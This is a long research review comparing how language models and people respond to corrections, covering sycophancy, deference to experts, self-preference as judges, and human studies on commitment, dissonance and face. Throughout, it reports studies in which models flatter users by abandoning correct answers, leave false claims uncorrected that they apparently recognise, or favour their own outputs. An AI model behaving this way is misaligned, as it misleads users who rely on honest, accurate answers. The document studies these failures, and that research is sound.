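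Feedback does help, however. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models fix a flawed response with and without a user's comments. With artificial flaws, feedback raised the rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On natural examples, it raised the rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

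Even with feedback, the small model left nearly half of the natural problems unsolved. Some of this apparent resistance may be inability. A model can adopt the letter C just by writing it, but to repair a flawed argument it must be able to do the reasoning. The findings of *Feedback Friction* and Kim and Khashabi's experiment can therefore both hold for the same model, which may readily accept a correction but be unable to carry it out.

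#### Tasks that leave no room for a correction

Models can also leave a user's error standing without agreeing with it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 false claims and presented each to eight models. The models nearly always corrected a claim presented on its own. GPT-5.1, for instance, corrected 96.3% of the claims. The researchers also embedded the same claims in routine requests, with some background, a format for the output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. Of the claims GPT-5.1 had corrected before, it left 89.6% uncorrected and complied with the request. This suppression rate was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight.

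These rates probably overstate how often a single request leads to suppression. The researchers put each claim in up to ten different requests and report how many tries it took to trigger suppression, so one failure in ten seems to have been enough to count. The effect still isn't rare, since the median was between one and four tries, depending on the model. The requests also told the models, in effect, not to voice their objections, so the study partly measures obedience to that instruction.

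Chen, Lin and colleagues argue that the models recognise the error internally and then suppress the correction. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representations of a claim were almost identical in the two settings, and the model assigned its words about the same probability. This is weak evidence, because a sentence would probably produce similar results in both settings whether it was true or false. Better evidence is that the model could correct the claim when it stood alone. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state toward the one that accompanied corrections, it corrected 58.2% of claims it had previously left uncorrected.

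This limits the explanation based on role labels. These false claims appeared in a user message, and in the relabelling experiments by Chen, Su and colleagues, models were much more likely to name an error when it appeared there. But the researchers also asked for an audit in those experiments. A user label may help a model reject a claim mainly when the model has been invited to do so.

### How one model can be stubborn and compliant

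GPT-4o-mini shows both failures in Kim and Khashabi's data. When it had chosen a wrong option and a formal message gave the right one without reasons, it accepted the correction only 5.3% of the time. On the same kind of questions, when it had chosen the right option and a user named a wrong one, also without reasons (for example, "The answer should be C"), it gave up its answer 61.2% of the time.

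This pattern makes more sense if the model's next move depends heavily on what the last message calls for, since a fixed trait such as stubbornness or a desire to please can't produce it alone. After a finished answer, the model ends its turn, so the 3 in Tsui's 1 + 1 example goes uncorrected. When given a routine request, it does the work and leaves the user's false premise uncorrected. When bluntly corrected, it revises its answer. The model can do all of this without checking whether the claim is true, and often it seems not to check.

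Kumaran and colleagues measured two opposing biases, one toward a visible earlier answer and one toward an adviser who disagrees. Both can operate in addition to this. Which bias is stronger varies by model and setting, so a developer who sees a model keep its answer in one test has little reason to expect the same in another.

### When deference is reasonable

All of this counts as sycophancy only if the models are wrong to defer, and often they may not be. Experts are more likely to be right than other people, so a model that ignored expertise would be discarding information.

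The design of most experiments makes deference look worse than it is. In Tang and Lin's main test, the dissenting assistant always gives the opposite answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, the dissenter is right only 10% of the time, but nothing in the conversation reveals this. An expert who was also right 90% of the time, and whose errors were independent of the model's, would usually agree with the model. When they disagreed on a yes-or-no question, each would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%, so a model that switched to the expert's answer would lose no accuracy on average. The fall of 1.9 to 16.1 points in accuracy that Tang and Lin found in their five main models therefore measures the effect of an assistant that always disagrees, not the effect of listening to experts.

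For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, whatever the right answer turns out to be. By that standard, models do some things right. The four frontier models followed a source more often as its stated record improved. In a test by Tang and Lin, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of answers, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the expert "may be wrong". But the size of the response can be unreasonable, as Gemma's reaction to coin-toss advice showed.

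#### Telling a low bar from poor judgement

An experiment with an older model helps to separate giving way to the speaker from accepting a valid correction, since high acceptance rates can reflect both. In *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a LessWrong post, Llama-2-13b-chat has correctly solved a school-level word problem, and a user insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The post's author changed the model's internal estimate of the user's education while leaving the text unchanged. A reader objected that an assistant should defer to competent users, so the author also tested the reverse case, in which the model had been wrong and the user was right.

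| Model's estimate of the user | Mistaken corrections accepted | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | 86% |
| Educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Uneducated | 39% | 64% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's readiness to answer yes from the ability to tell when yes is right, offers a way to read these numbers. Its measure of the second is

d′ = z(valid corrections accepted) − z(mistaken corrections accepted),

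where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero. Here d′ is 0.77 with the estimate unchanged, 0.70 for educated users and 0.64 for uneducated ones, so it hardly varies. The user's apparent education changed how low the bar was, and had little effect on how well the model told good corrections from bad ones.

Kim and Khashabi's averages also suggest that blunt assertion makes models give in more readily without making them worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. d′, a measure of that ability, is about 0.77 for the message "The answer should be C" and 0.64 for judging, although Kim and Khashabi conclude that the message makes models give in indiscriminately. These figures are rough because they combine eight models, and for Llama-3.3-70B the message removed nearly all discrimination.

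The reader's objection has some force, because a reasonable listener would lower the bar for a competent speaker. But d′ was very low for all three kinds of user. The problems were school arithmetic, and a model that checked the sum could accept nearly all valid corrections and reject nearly all mistaken ones, whoever made them. Llama's replies were shortest when it took the user to be educated, which suggests that it didn't check. The post's author proposes that a speaker's identity may affect how readily a model checks again, but that the check should decide the answer when a question is this easy to verify. Another reader replied that such sums may be hard for a weak model, which could reasonably let an expert's word decide. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, did better on the one problem that a reader tried and reported in a comment on the post. It recalculated, kept its answer and asked the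 user for a derivation.

Some effects of the speaker's identity can't be deference, because the speaker makes no claim for the model to defer to. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking* describes a test of three older models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short biography of the user. All three became less accurate when the biography suggested less education, even though the user's schooling had no bearing on which option was correct.

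#### Approval and evidence

If models agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they also told the models that only factual accuracy counted toward the score. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally either way.

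This makes it unlikely that the models were tailoring these answers to their audience, but training for approval could still be part of the cause. Such training could leave a model with a habit of overweighting what users say, and the habit could persist when the audience is a grader. Pan and colleagues' result on preference training suggests that this is part of the explanation.

Shapira and colleagues also searched two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for weights that supported sycophantic answers. They identified 1,000, out of billions, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and kept most of their other abilities. But they also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, including when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources,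 about a third of the weights were the same. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy with different random samples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete. The link may also be limited to factual claims, because the researchers found no consistent evidence that flattering feedback or excessive validation relies on the same mechanism.

The same coupling appears in the frontier models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it is also much harder to correct. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right. If the averages weight both halves equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false claims,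 and Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of their true ones.

System prompts that warned against sycophancy didn't solve this. They mentioned only the user, but they reduced the influence of credible sources as well as the user's. There is some evidence that training can help. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, models became significantly better at telling helpful information from harmful after fine-tuning on varied examples in which users and documents were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

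## How people handle corrections of their own errors, and how far the comparison holds

Psychologists have studied for decades how people react to being told they are wrong, and much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to language models comes from that work. "Commitment" and "choice-supportive bias" originally described people, and the terms also imply causes for the behaviour. A person may hold on to a wrong answer to avoid regret, feel consistent or avoid looking foolish. It is far from clear that a language model has any of these reasons. Some of the best-known findings about people have also held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments, so they need checking too.

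### Writing a judgement down

For *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was so easy that people who did it alone averaged less than one error. Each student completed two series of 18 trials. In each series, three other participants agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, so each student had 24 opportunities to follow them into a mistake.

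In the face-to-face version, the other three were the experimenters' accomplices and spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the supposed answers of the others as lights on a panel. Some students also wrote down their own judgement on each trial before they learned what the others thought. They used a signed sheet that went to the experimenter, an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, or a "Magic Pad" that they wiped clean after each trial. These are the average numbers of errors in the direction of the group:

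| Student's first judgement | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Not written down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| On a Magic Pad | not tested | 3.90 |
| On an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| On a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

The Magic Pad is the purest case of private commitment, since nobody else would see what the student had written. Writing on it removed about a third of the errors, while writing on an unsigned sheet removed more than three quarters. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who had written something permanent felt that others could see it. That would make visibility important, but signing the sheet and handing it in worked no better than leaving it unsigned and throwing it away. With only 11 to 13 students behind each number, the smaller differences are unreliable.

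Deutsch and Gerard also separated two reasons for going along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' judgements as evidence. Under normative influence, they try to meet other people's expectations or their own. The anonymous students still made many errors, so informational influence probably played a part. But expectations could have a strong effect even without a face-to-face audience. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, anonymous students made 12.47 errors on average, although each error lowered their group's score.

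In this experiment, commitment made people more accurate because their first judgements were nearly always right and the group was wrong. Seeing its own first answer similarly made Gemma 3 12B less likely to change that answer when an adviser disagreed. We can't tell from either result whether the person or the model had become better at judging the objection.

### Spending more on one's own decision

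Sticking with a decision looks worse when the decision has failed. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 students make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive 10 million dollars, and others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions.

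Students gave the original division more money when they had chosen it themselves, and more when it had done badly. Responsibility and failure together had an additional effect. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest again because withdrawing would mean admitting they had been wrong. Researchers call the behaviour escalation of commitment.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people online. The effect of responsibility replicated, at 0.41 standard deviations, but the rest of the pattern did not. After bad results, participants who had chosen the failing division gave it 8.41 million dollars, less than half of the new money, while those who had not chosen it gave it 6.99 million. After good results, the amounts were 11.49 and 9.02 million. Responsibility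 therefore added 1.42 million after a failure and 2.47 million after a success. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, but the self-justification theory predicts a larger increase after a failure.

Other results are also mixed. In a meta-analytic review of more than 160 studies, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money or time. But Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. An older study of 257 students, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that it can occur without them.

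People who pick a division presumably think it is the better one, and may still think so later. This could explain some of the effect of responsibility, but people also seem to favour their own decisions beyond what they believe about the quality of those decisions. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* compared people's own decisions with decisions that a computer had made, either at random or by choosing the option with the highest expected value. Participants reinvested more after their own decisions, even when they knew that the computer's had been optimal and even after the researchers controlled for their preferences.

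Why they do so is less clear. Regret is a popular explanation, but Dhanda and colleagues also repeated two influential experiments on regret, with 441 and 568 participants, and could not reproduce the main result of either. In the second, which involved a bet on when a bus would arrive, personal responsibility made no reliable difference either.

### Believing that one made a choice

People tend to remember good features of the options they chose and bad features of the ones they rejected. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, showed that this bias depends on what people believe they chose. Participants who misremembered their choice favoured the option they thought they had picked. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories then favoured that option.

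The false reminder is the closest human equivalent of prefill. But it may fail because people can check it against their own memory, while a model has no record except the text.

One explanation for the memory bias is that people infer what they can't clearly remember. If I chose this flat, it was probably the nicer one, so the balcony I vaguely remember was probably there. Benney and Henkel (2006) found support for this by assigning options to some participants. Participants showed no bias toward their option when they thought it had been assigned at random, but they did when they thought someone had used a personality profile to pick it in their best interest, just as they did after a free choice.

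Sharot (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tested whether inference is enough by having people choose "blind", before they had seen the alternatives. Such a choice carries no information about which option is better. People still rated an option more highly after choosing it this way, but not when a computer had chosen it. Some participants may have believed that their blind choice reflected a hunch, so inference isn't fully excluded. As with language models, it is hard to separate loyalty to a choice from trust in whatever led to it.

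### One's own argument under someone else's name

The closest human parallel to the experiments on role and authorship is *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016). In an online study, 237 people solved five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and wrote an argument for each answer they chose. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could then change their answer.

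On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument from a few minutes before as another person's. The "reminder" of the participant's answer named one that the participant had never given. This was the right answer if the participant's original answer had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if it had been right.

When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. Participants who hadn't noticed the trick rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they weren't simply being contrary.

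A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether reconsidering the problem was enough to explain the improvement. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 13% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, a difference too small to show that they could tell which were wrong. But when they were shown their own arguments as if someone else had written them, the people who didn't notice rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their arguments for right ones.

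Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness. On their view, people check arguments carefully when they disagree with the conclusion and hardly at all when they agree. This makes sense if reasoning evolved for discussion, since the other side will point out weaknesses in a person's own arguments, while accepting a bad argument from someone else can be harmful.

The experiment changed more than the author's name, however. Participants also came to believe they held a different answer, so they were judging an argument against their supposed position. Trouche and colleagues attribute the effect to disagreement and think people would be just as lenient with a stranger's argument if they agreed with its conclusion. Some of the rejections may also reflect loyalty to the false reminder, much like the false memories in Henkel and Mather's experiment.

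A good part of the apparent improvement could also come from seeing the right answer on a shorter list. In the first round, participants chose among five answers, and 41% of those who later missed the swap were right. In the last round, nearly all of them ended up with one of the two answers on the screen, one of which was always right, and 62% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between those two.

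The sample is also selective. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so the remaining half may have paid little attention. But only about a third of those who said they had noticed could identify the altered problem, which suggests that many of them had not caught it.

If we treat the returned arguments as corrections of the participants' supposed answers, we can measure people's discrimination with d′, which we also used to compare Llama-2's responses to right and wrong users. In the first experiment, people accepted 59% of valid arguments and 34% of mistaken ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.63. In the second, it was about 0.68. Llama-2's values ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. The tasks are too different to rank people against Llama-2, but people who fail to recognise their own argument are not especially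 good at judging whether it is valid.

### How much weight people give to advice

Selective laziness concerns arguments, and people often get advice without any. Experiments on advice typically ask for an estimate, such as the year of a historical event, then show the participant another person's estimate and invite a revision. We can write the result as

revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice,

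where w is the weight on the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they call egocentric discounting. People also form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

Giving a single adviser's opinion too little weight sometimes adds only a little error. Suppose that both people's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. The best weight for the advice is then 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.71σ, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.76σ.

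People lose more accuracy by overweighting their own estimate when they have more advisers. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight advisers as good as oneself, the plain average of all nine estimates has an error of 0.33σ. Someone who keeps a weight of 0.7 on their own estimate and spreads the rest evenly over the eight has an error of 0.71σ, more than twice as large.

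Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinions and can't see the reasons behind anyone else's. This explanation doesn't require pride. Discounting may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that it looks like an error in the laboratory partly because laboratory advisers are honest, while people who trust too easily elsewhere can suffer for it.

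Who gives the advice seems to matter less once people examine the reasons. According to Mercier and Sperber (2019), a speaker's status should affect how much effort listeners make to understand an argument, but the same effort should lead to the same result whoever is speaking. They report an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments.

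### Face

In his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*, the sociologist Erving Goffman described "face" as the positive value that people claim for themselves through the position others think they have taken in an encounter. A visible mistake threatens face. People can avoid the subject, or they can repair the damage through a ritual in which someone points out the mistake, the person at fault apologises or makes light of it, the others accept this, and the person shows gratitude. Participants usually protect one another's face as well as their own, so a listener may let an error pass to spare the speaker.

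Brown and Levinson later built a theory of politeness on this idea. They distinguish positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish for freedom from interference. Correcting someone mainly threatens positive face. They describe the seriousness of such a threat as

W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The larger W is, the more indirectly people tend to speak, and when it is large enough they say nothing. A junior doctor might therefore tell a friend "that's the wrong dose" but ask a senior colleague whether the dose is the usual one.

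People will pay to save face. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Bert Brown, teenage boys played a bargaining game against an opponent who exploited them. They then received messages, supposedly from an audience of their peers, about how they had come across. In later rounds they could retaliate, but harsher retaliation cost them more of their winnings. Boys told they had looked weak and foolish retaliated more harshly than boys told they had looked good for playing fair. They were more willing to do this when they thought the opponent didn't know how much it cost them, perhaps because it would also have been embarrassing to be seen making the sacrifice.

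Face is how others regard a person, so it requires an audience. It matters more when people have reputations, because looking foolish today can affect how others treat them tomorrow. A chat model has an audience in the user, but without a memory feature it carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so it has no reputation of its own to protect. If a model protects anyone's face, it is more likely the user's. A model that doesn't correct a user's false premise behaves much like a polite guest, and training on human approval would reward that.

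### Free choice, in people and in GPT-4o

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. The theory holds that people try to reduce it, often by changing a belief to fit what they have done. In the standard test, called induced compliance, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their attitude more than those who had to write it, because people who had no choice can blame the experimenter.

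In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and included 3,822 in the main analysis. Most laboratories asked two groups of students to argue for an unpopular policy, higher tuition fees. They told one group that taking part was entirely up to them and simply told the other to begin. A third group freely wrote about other possible policies. All three groups then rated the unpopular policy on a scale from 1 to 9.

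Students who freely wrote an essay for the policy gave it an average rating of 2.60, and those required to write one gave it 2.66. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14, so writing the essay did change attitudes, but freedom to refuse made no difference. The experiment this one was modeled on had reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each condition.

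The students' discomfort only partly fits dissonance theory. Those who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. But in the free-choice group, the more conflicted students were less favourable toward the policy afterwards, when under the theory conflict should have made them more favourable. The students may instead have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, though the researchers don't rule out dissonance.

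Critics replied that the group without a choice had rated its freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answer that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still counted as support for the theory. Another reanalysis found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and that people with strong views may feel less free and also be less likely to change their attitudes. They accept that one failed replication doesn't refute dissonance theory, but it does make free choice an unreliable basis for comparing people with models.

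Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, the model's ratings shifted toward the essay's position even though the researchers had told it in the prompt not to base its answers on what it had written. In a second study, the shift was larger when the prompt implied that GPT-4o had chosen which essay to write.

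The basic shift is easy to explain without dissonance. An essay praising Putin is still in the model's context when it gives its rating, and an instruction to ignore text doesn't remove its influence. Presenting the same essay as another writer's work would be a useful control. The effect of choice also has a simple explanation. A writer who chose to praise someone is more likely to mean it than one who had to, so a system that predicts what the writer will say next should predict a higher rating after a free choice.

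Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's behavior as a functional analogue of human selfhood and leave open how far the mechanism resembles the human one. That caution is wise. GPT-4o showed the effect described in psychology textbooks, but the effect did not appear in the largest human test so far, which involved students in 39 laboratories.

### Four ways to test the comparison

The accounts of human behavior predict different effects on how strongly someone defends an earlier answer when researchers change its apparent author, remove the audience, impose the choice or allow a private revision. Some of the predictions below are looser than others because the theories barely address certain cases.

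| Human account | Apparent author is someone else | No audience | Choice was imposed | Private revision allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification, dissonance | Weaker defence | Defence remains | Weaker defence | Defence remains |
| Inference from having chosen | Depends on the author's reliability | No change | Weaker if the choice was random | No change |
| Selective laziness | Closer checking if one disagrees | No change | Depends on agreement | Little benefit |
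| Discounting of advice | Own opinion loses its advantage | No change | Weaker, as one has fewer reasons | No change |
| Face-saving | Little defence | Little defence | Weaker, as one has an excuse | Quiet correction |

#### Authorship

Several model results match the human pattern. Gemma gave up its visible answers more easily when the prompt attributed them to another model. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested judged their own patches more accurately in a fresh context, much as people judged their own arguments more accurately under another name. The outside labels that Chen, Su and colleagues used also made models name false steps more often, but perhaps only because the models became more critical in general.

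The comparison between people and models is weaker on what triggers the leniency. In people, believing that something is their own is enough. Henkel and Mather changed people's memories with a false reminder, and Trouche's participants criticised their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them. In models, being told who wrote the code mattered much less than the code's position in the conversation and who had really written it. Many of Trouche's participants failed to recognise their own words after a few minutes, whereas something about a model's own text seems to affect it whether or not anyone identifies the author.

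No model experiment described so far repeats the full swap. To do so, a researcher could tell a model that it had answered B when it had answered A, then present its own argument for A as a user's objection. The closest experiment is Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, in which Gemma usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it. Trouche's participants kept the false answer more often than not, but their problems were much harder.

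#### Advice

People and models err in opposite directions when they receive advice. People give it too little weight, while Gemma 3 12B overreacted to disagreement even when it could see its own first answer.

Yaniv's explanation might account for some of this difference. People remember at least some of their reasons, while Gemma saw only the letter it had chosen. If missing reasons are the cause, a model that can read its own reasoning should discount advice as people do. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the models could read their own reasoning. When a user presented the rival argument in full, GPT-4.1 kept its own answer about 64% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B about 14%, although each model's own answer had been right on roughly half of the questions. So GPT-4.1 seems to discount advice somewhat as people do, but Llama-3.3-70B doesn't. Even GPT-4.1 may have kept its answer because it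 found the same flawed reasoning convincing twice, not because the reasoning was its own.

Giving reasons made the rival answer more persuasive, as Yaniv's account would predict. But the blunt "The answer should be C" was even more persuasive, which neither Yaniv's account nor Mercier and Sperber's would predict.

#### Audience

If face-saving explained users' influence, that influence should fall when users can't see the reply, but Shapira and colleagues found no drop. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who could not see one another made somewhat fewer errors, although some doubted that they were anonymous.

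This test concerns giving in to a user. It doesn't show whether a model defends its own mistakes less when nobody will read the answer, the case face-saving explains best in people. The 1 + 1 example already fits the face-saving explanation badly, because a speaker worried about looking foolish would be unlikely to leave "The answer is 3" uncorrected in front of someone who could see it was wrong.

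Silent repair fits the comparison with people better. Qwen2.5-72B recalculated without mentioning the false step, much as a person might fix a mistake and hope no one noticed. It named the error more readily when the claim also appeared as a user's statement, though Brown and Levinson's theory would predict some hesitation there, since correcting a user threatens the user's face. Simple recalculation explains the silence at least as well as face-saving does, and a test that varied only who would read the reasoning could help to distinguish the two explanations.

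#### Free choice and private revision

GPT-4o shifted more after an apparent choice, and Zhuang and colleagues found that models favoured their earlier choices more when they seemed to be in control. Both results fit classical dissonance theory, but they could be explained equally well if the models inferred that they had good reasons for their earlier choices. Sharot's design could separate these explanations. A model would choose between two labels, learn only afterwards which options they stood for, and then rate both. If its ratings rose only for the option it had picked, such an inference would be a poor explanation.

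Private revision is the hardest of the four to reproduce in a model. People can erase what they wrote on a Magic Pad and still remember it, but a model's earlier reply is both its memory and its public statement, so removing the reply from the context removes both.

To test whether public commitment matters to models, a researcher could place the same first answer either in a model's hidden reasoning or in a message the user has seen, and then have the user object. If it does matter, the model should defend the answer more when the user has seen it. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason privately before it rated its own code did not consistently make it less lenient. A face-saving explanation predicts an honest judgement at least in private, so this result counts against it, but only weakly, because the model still had to give its rating to someone.

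### Similar behaviour and similar causes

A model can defend its earlier answer as a person would, without the discomfort or fear of embarrassment that might move a person to do so. PsyPost quotes Lehr as saying that GPT-4o was mimicking a deep human drive, and "mimicking" may be the accurate word.

Models learn from text written by people who had reputations to protect and decisions to justify. If models stand by earlier answers because speakers in that text usually do, they could act as if they were justifying themselves when they have nothing to justify. This could mislead a user just as much as a person's self-justification.

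Models may have learned how people behave in ordinary life, or how psychologists say people behave. GPT-4o's response to free choice fits the second explanation surprisingly well, since decades of articles and textbooks report that effect and the large replication appeared only in 2024. Researchers could test this by running Staw's experiment on models. If models invested most in a division that they had chosen and that had failed, they would be reproducing the result of the 1976 article rather than the behavior of the 400 people who repeated the experiment. Researchers could also disguise a famous experiment with an unfamiliar topic and procedure. The effect should shrink if models learned it from the psychology literature, but persist if they learned it from everyday writing.

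The overreaction to advice is harder to trace to human text in general, because people in experiments underreact to advice. A narrower source could be the behaviour of shop assistants and call-centre staff, who often give way to customers who are wrong. Training on human preferences pushes a model toward that kind of character. Armstrong's experiment gives some evidence that the character matters, since one version of Qwen3-4B followed its earlier answers far more often when cast as an assistant than when cast as a survey respondent. Repeating the advice test on Gemma with the model cast as a judge or a stubborn professor would show how much its compliance depends on its role.

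## Where the explanations disagree, and what the evidence shows

Several findings seem to contradict each other. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work leniently, but researchers using other comparisons have found little or no leniency. Telling a model who wrote a text had almost no effect in some experiments and reliably changed scores in others. Many results also come from models that developers have since replaced.

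### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. A model that rejects a correction to its own draft might also reject the same correction to anyone else's. An experiment on authorship has to rule out both possibilities.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used a program to determine which corrections were valid. The study used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a certain word. Models wrote drafts, and IFEval's official checker identified the ones that broke an instruction. For each of these drafts, the researchers generated small edits and kept one that made the draft follow an instruction it had broken, without breaking another.

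Two models then each accepted or rejected the edit. One had written the draft and received the edit as the next message in the same conversation. The other, from a different developer, received the same draft in a fresh context that described it only as a draft response. Neither model's input indicated that the edit had passed a check.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). If models defended their own writing, the gap should have been positive.

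A study of this size would miss a true gap of less than about 8 points more often than not. But the estimate was below zero, so the interval allows for only slight defensiveness. Author models could be up to 12.9 points more willing to accept an edit than the other models, but at most 2.7 points less willing. Taken at face value, this is good evidence against the idea that models protect their own drafts.

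The problem is that the comparison models differed greatly in how strict they were:

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects the edit | Other model rejects the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The four author models rejected edits at nearly the same rate, while the rate for the other models varied fivefold. Pooling the four rows doesn't necessarily remove the effect of differences in strictness, because a strict model may have judged more drafts than it wrote. The obvious control is to test the author model in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues did this, but Guey and Bougault did not, so we don't know how often Llama would have rejected these edits if the draft hadn't been part of its own conversation.

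Two opposing biases may also have cancelled out. The author received the edit as a follow-up from the user, a format that made most models easier to persuade in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. The study also included no harmful edits, so a model that accepted every edit would have got a perfect score.

When authors did reject an edit, they cited a flaw in it in 38 of 39 cases. These stated reasons are weak evidence of why they rejected it, since a defensive model would also need to give a reason. But some of the objections may have been fair. One author complained that the edit added the required name to a limerick and broke the rhyme scheme, which the checker doesn't test.

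#### Uncertain judges

The idea that models favour their own text comes mainly from research on models as judges. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) offers a more mundane explanation for much of this. If a model answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so judging the answers will be hard for it too. It may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and it might have voted for a wrong answer from any other source as well.

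They tested this by swapping the judge's losing answer for one by another model that had lost to the same rival answer. The measure of self-preference is then

self-preference = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer).

On a set of math problems, Llama-3.1-70B did not favor its own losing answers over other models'. It voted for its own 28.3% of the time and for other models' slightly more often, so its self-preference was −2.1 points. When the researchers repeated Panickssery's summary task, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often.

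Across repeats of four earlier studies, this control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%. That average understates the remaining bias for some models, because a model that turns out to favour others counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On the mathematical problems, the average reduction was 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own losing answers by 20 points. About half of the effects remained statistically significant, and larger models still tended to show more bias.

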